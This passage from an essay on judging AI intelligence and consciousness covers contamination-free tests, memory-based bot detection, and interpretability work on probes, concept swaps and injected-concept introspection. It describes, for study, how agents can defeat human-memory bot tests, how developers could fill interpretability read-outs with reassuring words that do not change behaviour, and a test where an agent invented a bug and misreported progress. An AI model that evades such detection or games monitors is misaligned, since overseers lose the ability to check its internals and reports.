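Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection, which they call the "audience problem", would apply even to a perfect filter. The test is for people who worry that an AI could convincingly appear conscious without having the right internal structure. But they should also suspect that an unconscious system could pass the test, for instance through some mechanism that makes it talk about souls without experiencing anything. People who don't have the worry have little need for such a strict test. Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the test could be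 useful to theorists with certain views, and perhaps in combination with other tests.

The audience problem is much less serious for functional intelligence. If a sceptic thinks a system solved a problem only because its training data contained the solution, removing the solution answers the objection.

Limiting the training data by date is simpler than filtering it by topic. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after each model's training data ended. A developer could go much further by training a language model only on text written before a chosen date, then asking it about something people discovered later.

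For example, a model trained only on text from before 1909 could be told that when physicists fired alpha particles at thin gold foil, most passed through but a few bounced back. Ernest Rutherford explained this in 1911 by proposing that nearly all of an atom's mass is concentrated in a tiny nucleus. If the model reached the same conclusion, nobody could say it was repeating Rutherford. The evaluators would also know which answer to look for, unlike with an unsolved problem.

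Such an experiment would need care, because scanned books often have the wrong date, and a modern edition of an old text may include an introduction that mentions later discoveries. The question can also give too much away, since an examiner who knows about the nucleus may describe only the results that point to it. Discoveries usually have forerunners, and a correct answer might owe something to the Japanese physicist Hantaro Nagaoka, who proposed an atom with a heavy centre in 1904. A wrong answer would be hard to interpret, because Rutherford's contemporaries did not find the explanation at once either, and a model trained only on text from before 1909 would have much less to learn from.

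Unlike an altered riddle, a date-limited test still works after it is published, because a developer can exclude the test from the training data along with everything else written after the chosen date. But it can only be used on models trained for the purpose. A commercial chatbot has almost certainly read about Rutherford, so the test could not directly measure that chatbot's ability.

### Choosing points or avoiding pain

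Researchers have also tried to avoid the gaming problem by studying a system's choices instead of what it says about itself. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted a method from animal research. If an animal tolerates an uncomfortable temperature to reach better food, but gives up when the temperature becomes too extreme, scientists take this as some evidence that it feels discomfort and weighs it against pleasure.

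Birch and other researchers asked nine language models to play a game in which the goal was to get as many points as possible. The models could choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, but the researchers told them that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain. The researchers described the pain either with a number from 1 to 10 or with words ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times. When they left out the pain, every model chose 3 every time.

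With the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the threatened pain was low and mostly avoided 3 when the pain was high. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06. If it chose 3 in 90% of games at one level, it would do so in about 35% at the next and 3% at the one after that. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

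Some results were odd. Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of games when the pain was "extremely intense", but in only 8% when it was "excruciating". When the researchers offered pleasure for choosing 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points.

Keeling and colleagues did not claim that the game could settle whether a model is sentient, and said that its evidence is weaker than any comparable evidence from animals. Animals have bodies and nervous systems similar to ours in relevant ways, and an animal that avoids extreme cold did not learn to do so from human writing. Language models are trained on many descriptions of people accepting mild pain for a reward and refusing severe pain, so a model could reproduce this pattern in a game without feeling anything.

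Mimicry can therefore extend to a system's choices as well as its words. Choices are evidence of a capacity only when human writing would not lead us to expect the same choices from a system without it. The game gives better evidence of a different ability, one that doesn't require ever having been in pain. Keeling and colleagues write that some models seem to have "granular models of the motivational force of affective states", meaning that they represent how strongly pains and pleasures of different intensities move people to act.

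### Flugblogs and other human associations

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) proposed questions that he thought only a being with human experience could answer as a human would. He called them "subcognitive" because they reveal the unconscious associations people build up by living in the world.

In one of French's tests, the witnesses see strings of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether each is a word. People recognise "butter" faster after "bread" than after an unrelated word. In another, they rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a new breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. People who have never seen either word will tend to dislike the first, which sounds like "ugh" and "blob", and find the second rather sweet, because it recalls "snugly" and "cuddly". French also suggested asking how good dry leaves are as hiding places.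 Anyone who has jumped into a pile of leaves knows the answer, though no dictionary entry for "leaf" mentions hiding.

The interrogator first puts the questions to a group of people, then asks both witnesses the same questions and declares the one whose answers are closer to the group's average to be human. French argued that a machine was very unlikely to pass, because nobody could program in the strength of the association between every pair of human concepts. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) claimed that such questions could even detect physical differences between the witnesses.

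The argument was stronger before pretraining, which gives a model associations without anyone programming them. In 2001, Turney had already claimed that a simple program could give humanlike answers to subcognitive questions by measuring how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed even on simple questions, because it could not take account of context or of how concepts were related. This was a good objection to a program that only counted words, but it does not apply in the same way to modern language models, which respond to context.

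French's scoring method also has a flaw that favours machines. Suppose people's ratings of a name typically differ from the average by 2 points on the ten-point scale. A human witness's squared difference will then be about 4 per question. A machine that is always 1.5 points away from the average has a squared difference of only 2.25, so over 100 questions it will almost certainly be closer to the average than the person. The interrogator will then mistake the machine for the human, even though no real person would be so consistently typical. To avoid this, the interrogator would have to check whether the answers vary as much as an individual's do.

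French's most lasting point is that such questions detect only human intelligence shaped by a particular culture. He compared the Turing test to a test for flight on an imaginary island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's two philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify that something can fly only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail. To study intelligence in general, French suggested, we may do better to look at abilities such as learning new concepts and adapting old ones to a new environment.

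### Remembering too much

More recent tests identify machines by what they do better than people. In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) wanted to stop AI agents from posing as participants in online psychology studies. Agents can now solve many of the simple challenges that used to keep bots out, so Schug and Lake used a standard test in which participants recall a series of items in order. By fitting a model of human memory to the answers, they could distinguish people from language models, even when they told the language models to imitate human memory limits.

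*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine language models on ten memory tasks. The tasks included repeating strings of digits, retelling short stories and answering questions about a map that was no longer visible. The people remembered an average of 6.88 digits, while every model remembered all twenty in the longest string. The models were close to perfect on the other tasks too.

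Telling the models to behave like human participants usually made little difference. On the digit task, it did not change how closely any model's scores matched people's, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Reminding the models that people have limited memories helped a few of them. A persona prompt made GPT-4.5 more convincing in conversation, but the prompts in this experiment seldom made the models' memory resemble a person's.

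An interrogator would still have to choose the memory task carefully. According to *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), models make some of the same mistakes as people when they have to recognise words from a list. For example, they often say a word was on the list when it is only closely related to the words that were. When asked to recall the list instead, they are almost perfect.

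Wang and colleagues also showed how to defeat such tests. They let each model keep only four short notes while reading the material, then made it answer from the notes alone. The models' scores became much more humanlike on several tasks, including the digit task. However, the models did not always forget the same things as people, so a more detailed test might still distinguish them from people.

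Developers have honest reasons to make models forget as people do. A company that trains teaching software on simulated pupils needs those pupils to forget things, and Wang and colleagues found that models with more humanlike memory were better at predicting which documents people would learn from. Tests based on human forgetting may therefore stop working even if nobody tries to cheat on them.

These tests can protect a psychology study from bots as long as they work, but they are a poor measure of ability. A language model that repeats twenty digits is recognisable as a machine because its memory is better than ours. If a developer restricts it to four notes, it will seem more human but be able to do less.

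### Editing text to seem human

People can also try to stay ahead of machines by changing how they write. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives the word "delve" as the best-known example. Its use in scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, which uses it unusually often. Once researchers pointed this out, "delve" became less common in new scientific abstracts, and the publicity made it a less useful sign of machine writing. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often but which had attracted less attention, kept spreading.

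Mezeklieva tested what might happen if people kept adapting and machines kept learning from them. She began with 21 news articles of about 200 words each, all written by GPT-5.2. For each article, one participant edited the text to make it seem more human and explained the changes. GPT-5.2 then inferred the participant's strategies from the edits and explanations, and applied those strategies to other articles. The next participant saw two of these articles as examples of machine writing, and had to make the previous participant's text seem even more human. This continued for five rounds, with 105 participants.

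The experiment would have stopped work on an article if two participants in a row had said their edits had not helped, but this never happened. Only five participants said so, one in the first round, one in the fourth and three in the fifth. Three of these five participants had made no edits.

These answers are weak evidence that the edits worked. Mezeklieva acknowledges that people who have just edited a text may be inclined to think they improved it, and no independent judges compared the versions. The participants would probably have given similar answers even if their edits had made no difference. The increase in negative answers in the last round might mean that the task was getting harder, but three cases are too few to tell.

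The changes to the texts are better established, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Vocabulary became less varied with each round. Sentence structure stayed about as complex, and a small rise in errors was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Many participants said they had replaced formal words with simpler ones or shortened sentences. Mezeklieva suggests that people working alone and under time pressure may simplify because it is the easiest change to make. Simplifying is probably also one of the easiest changes for a language model to copy.

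## Adding evidence from training records and model internals

Someone who only talks to a chatbot has to judge it by its replies. Its developers also know what text they trained it on, and researchers with access to the network can inspect and change the numbers it computes while producing a reply. This information can make weak evidence from a conversation strong, or show that it was worth almost nothing.

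### What a training record can rule out

Suppose systems that can solve a certain kind of problem answer a question correctly 95% of the time. Systems that can't solve such problems do equally well if the question was in their training data, but otherwise get it right only 5% of the time. If there is a 60% chance that the question was in the data, an incapable system has a 59% chance of answering correctly, so the likelihood ratio of a correct answer, for capable versus incapable systems, is about 1.6. If the developer searches the data and the question isn't there, the ratio rises to 19. If the question is there, the ratio falls to 1.

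A search for the exact wording would miss a translation, or the same problem with different names and numbers, so the ratio of 19 is justified only if the search also covers such variants. If the search finds the question, the system may have recalled the answer, but a capable system might have worked it out anyway. The answer therefore no longer helps distinguish recall from reasoning.

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial chatbot's training data. Gilestro lists several partial substitutes, including canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters that test-makers put in their files. If a model can complete the string, its training data probably included the test, though the test may have been there even if the model can't.

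### Othello-GPT

Researchers who train their own model can control its training record completely. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A move's legality therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which change throughout the game.

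The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3. Nobody gave the network the rules or a picture of the board, and the symbols for the squares didn't indicate which squares were neighbours. Its only task was to predict the next move. Before training, its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time. After training, this fell to 0.01% in games it had not seen.

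To rule out recall, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Because Othello's board is symmetric, each withheld game is a rotated or reflected copy of a game that could have been in the training data. But the network could use this only by learning how the squares correspond, which takes more than remembering lists of moves.

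As Othello-GPT processes a game, each of its eight layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Li and colleagues next trained a separate classifier to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the classifier misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they used an untrained network. Othello-GPT's activations therefore contained an accurate description of the board, although the network had only received lists of moves. This didn't show that the network used the description to choose its moves.

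The researchers therefore changed the internal board. For example, they could adjust the activations until the classifier labelled a white disc on E6 as black. They repeated the change in the later layers, which would otherwise still carry information about the original board, and let the network finish its prediction. They compared its highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could never arise in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

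The impossible boards are the best evidence, because no training game could have contained them. The network must have had a fairly general procedure for working out legal moves from a board. It learned from random moves, so the experiment doesn't show that it could play well. The experiment also doesn't show that the network could do anything except Othello, or that a chatbot plays Othello the same way.

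Linear classifiers were wrong about more than 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the representation had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same network. So failing to find something inside a model is weak evidence that it isn't there. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

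A network can also change its method during training. Gilestro describes work by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. The network first memorised its examples and later developed a small algorithm based on trigonometry. This change was visible in the network's internals, but testing it with questions from the training examples would not have revealed it.

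### Unspoken steps in a language model

A chatbot might complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" by recalling a similar sentence, or by first working out that the animal is a spider. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such unspoken steps in Anthropic's Claude models.

The researchers found a pattern of activation for each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary. On average over 1,000 texts, this pattern made the model more likely to produce that word or fragment, either immediately or later. The pattern for "spider" was active while the model processed the sentence about webs, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant" and left the other activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from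 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing the unspoken step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken steps took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used the animal to find the number, and that the swap did not work merely because the "ant" pattern already contained a trace of "6".

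The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

These results show that the models often answered by combining facts rather than by retrieving a finished answer. The facts were familiar, since many texts mention that ants have six legs, so the results are only modest evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar problems. The failed swaps don't show that the models were reciting, because the method finds only concepts that the vocabulary can express in a single word or fragment and may have missed the concept the model was using.

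Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the most active patterns throughout much of the network. With the strongest suppression, the model answered almost no two-step questions correctly, but it remained fluent and could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. This is close to the comparison that Turing tests lack, between a system with an ability and an otherwise similar system without it. Nobody asked interrogators to judge the altered model, but they could have learned little from its fluency about whether it could reason in two steps.

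### Reports about injected concepts

A chatbot can imitate the way people describe their own thoughts, even if the description matches nothing in its network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected one.

To find the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so correct reports with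 an injection were at least six times as likely as false alarms without one.

The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The injected patterns also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. These results are good evidence for a narrow ability to detect injections, but the model failed most of the time. It may also have invented some of the details it reported, such as that a thought felt artificially placed. Lindsey did not claim that the model had subjective experience.

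Even this narrow ability may be only an ability to detect that something is unusual, because Lindsey's injections always made the model's state unusual as well as altering it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Anthropic's models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could notice an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

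*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how detection works in open models. Some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". In one model with public versions from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after preference training. But post-training also seems to teach models to deny having inner states. In another model, Gemma3-27B, removing a pattern associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

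A chatbot's "no" may therefore be a habit rather than a sign that it has detected nothing. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not there had been an injection. When the prompt explained how a model might detect an injection, the probability of a correct "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the probability of a false "yes" rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

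### Weighing behaviour and mechanism together

*The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* presents the philosopher Raphaël Millière's view that behaviour has hard limits as evidence of intelligence, and that demonstrating intelligence requires uncovering the mechanisms behind a system's behaviour. This requirement is too strong for functional intelligence. A system that keeps solving new kinds of problem when it cannot be recalling the answers has the ability to solve them, whether or not anyone knows how it works. But nobody can test every problem, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict performance on untested ones. Someone who knows that Othello-GPT works out legal moves from an internal representation of the board has good reason to expect it to handle positions nobody has tried.

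Gilestro proposes weighing both kinds of evidence with Bayes' theorem. He points out that Turing's test gives mechanisms no formal role, so people can ignore them when a performance impresses them and invoke them when they want to resist its implications. In his proposal, a system's architecture, training and internals set the prior, and its behaviour then updates it. Later in the same paper, he puts the mechanism in the likelihood together with the behaviour. Both versions work as long as nobody counts a finding twice. If I is the capacity, M the evidence about the mechanism and B the behaviour, then

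odds after = odds before × [P(M | I) ÷ P(M | not I)] × [P(B | I and M) ÷ P(B | not I and M)]

In an earlier example, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raised the probability of a capacity from 10% to only 14%. Suppose researchers also find signs of multi-step reasoning inside the system. If 60% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones would show such signs, the likelihood ratio for this finding is 6. If the signs are also unrelated to passing among capable systems and among incapable ones, the odds become 1:9 × 6 × 1.5, or 1:1, and the probability rises to 50%.

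But the two pieces of evidence may overlap. Suppose that, among systems that show these signs, incapable ones always pass and capable ones pass 90% of the time. Once the researchers know about the internals, the pass then has a ratio of 0.9, and the probability is about 38%. Evaluators need to check whether the same feature of the system explains both results before they multiply the two original ratios.

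Gilestro wants findings about mechanisms to lower the probability of intelligence in some cases and raise it in others. He argues that researchers have not found the lookup tables that sceptics might have expected, so denying intelligence should no longer be the default. But nobody could have built a table like Block's, so failing to find one is weak evidence of intelligence. Even if researchers understand a few circuits well, shortcuts may still produce much of a model's other behaviour.

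### Selected tasks and human standards

Researchers tend to study model internals on tasks they know how to analyse. Othello has exact rules, and the spider question has a single unstated step with a one-word name. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which other tasks will depend on the representations they found. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how the same models would draft a contract.

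Behavioural tests also cover only a selection of tasks, and in both cases evaluators can reduce the problem by sampling at random from the tasks they care about. Outside questioning also helps, though it is not independent replication. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers before the study was final, and the study changed partly in response.

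Another objection is that people don't ask for this kind of evidence about each other. Universities award mathematics degrees without scanning students' brains, and Gilestro notes that scientists credit octopuses and crows with intelligence without verifying any particular inner process. But examiners already know roughly what students can memorise and how they tend to go wrong, so they have less need to examine students' brains.

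Scientists study animals' brains when behaviour fits two explanations. Singh and colleagues describe a debate about whether animals monitor their own uncertainty or merely respond to difficult stimuli. Progress eventually required neural as well as behavioural evidence. Asking for similar evidence about a language model is not a double standard if its behaviour is just as ambiguous.

### When internals become a target

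Once developers know what evaluators look for inside a model, they can train for that too. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that training can change what their read-out displays. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests, patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active even when nobody asked it to reflect.

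The model's behaviour improved too. On one set of tasks, in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. It rose again to 0.22 when the researchers suppressed the patterns for ethical and reflective words, so in this case the patterns appear to have caused most of the improvement. But a developer might also find a way to fill the read-out with reassuring words that have no effect on what the model does.

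Experiments that change a model's internals are harder to game than those that only read them. If a model displayed "spider" but recalled the number 8 without using it, it would still answer 8 after researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". Developers could also train a model to pass the swap test, but a model that answered correctly after every new swap would have to use the intermediate step. Evaluators can also make gaming harder by keeping some of their methods out of training.

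### The Janus problem

The same finding about a model's internals can support opposite conclusions about consciousness. Jonathan Birch calls this the "Janus problem", after the Roman god with two faces. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of Claude's representations play a similar role. Someone who accepts the theory could count this as evidence that Claude is conscious, while someone who is confident that chatbots aren't conscious could take it as evidence that the theory is wrong or incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

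A similar dispute could arise about intelligence if people defined it by a particular mechanism. If researchers found that a model solves problems with thousands of shortcuts, one person might conclude that it isn't intelligent, and another that intelligence can consist of shortcuts. Functional intelligence depends on whether the shortcuts work on new problems, which evaluators can test.

Findings from a model's internals can still be ambiguous about its functional abilities, as Lindsey's injection results were. But the two explanations of those results implied different results for prompts that produced an unusual state without an injection, so Singh and colleagues could test them on other models. People who disagree about whether a global workspace is enough for consciousness have not agreed on a similar test.
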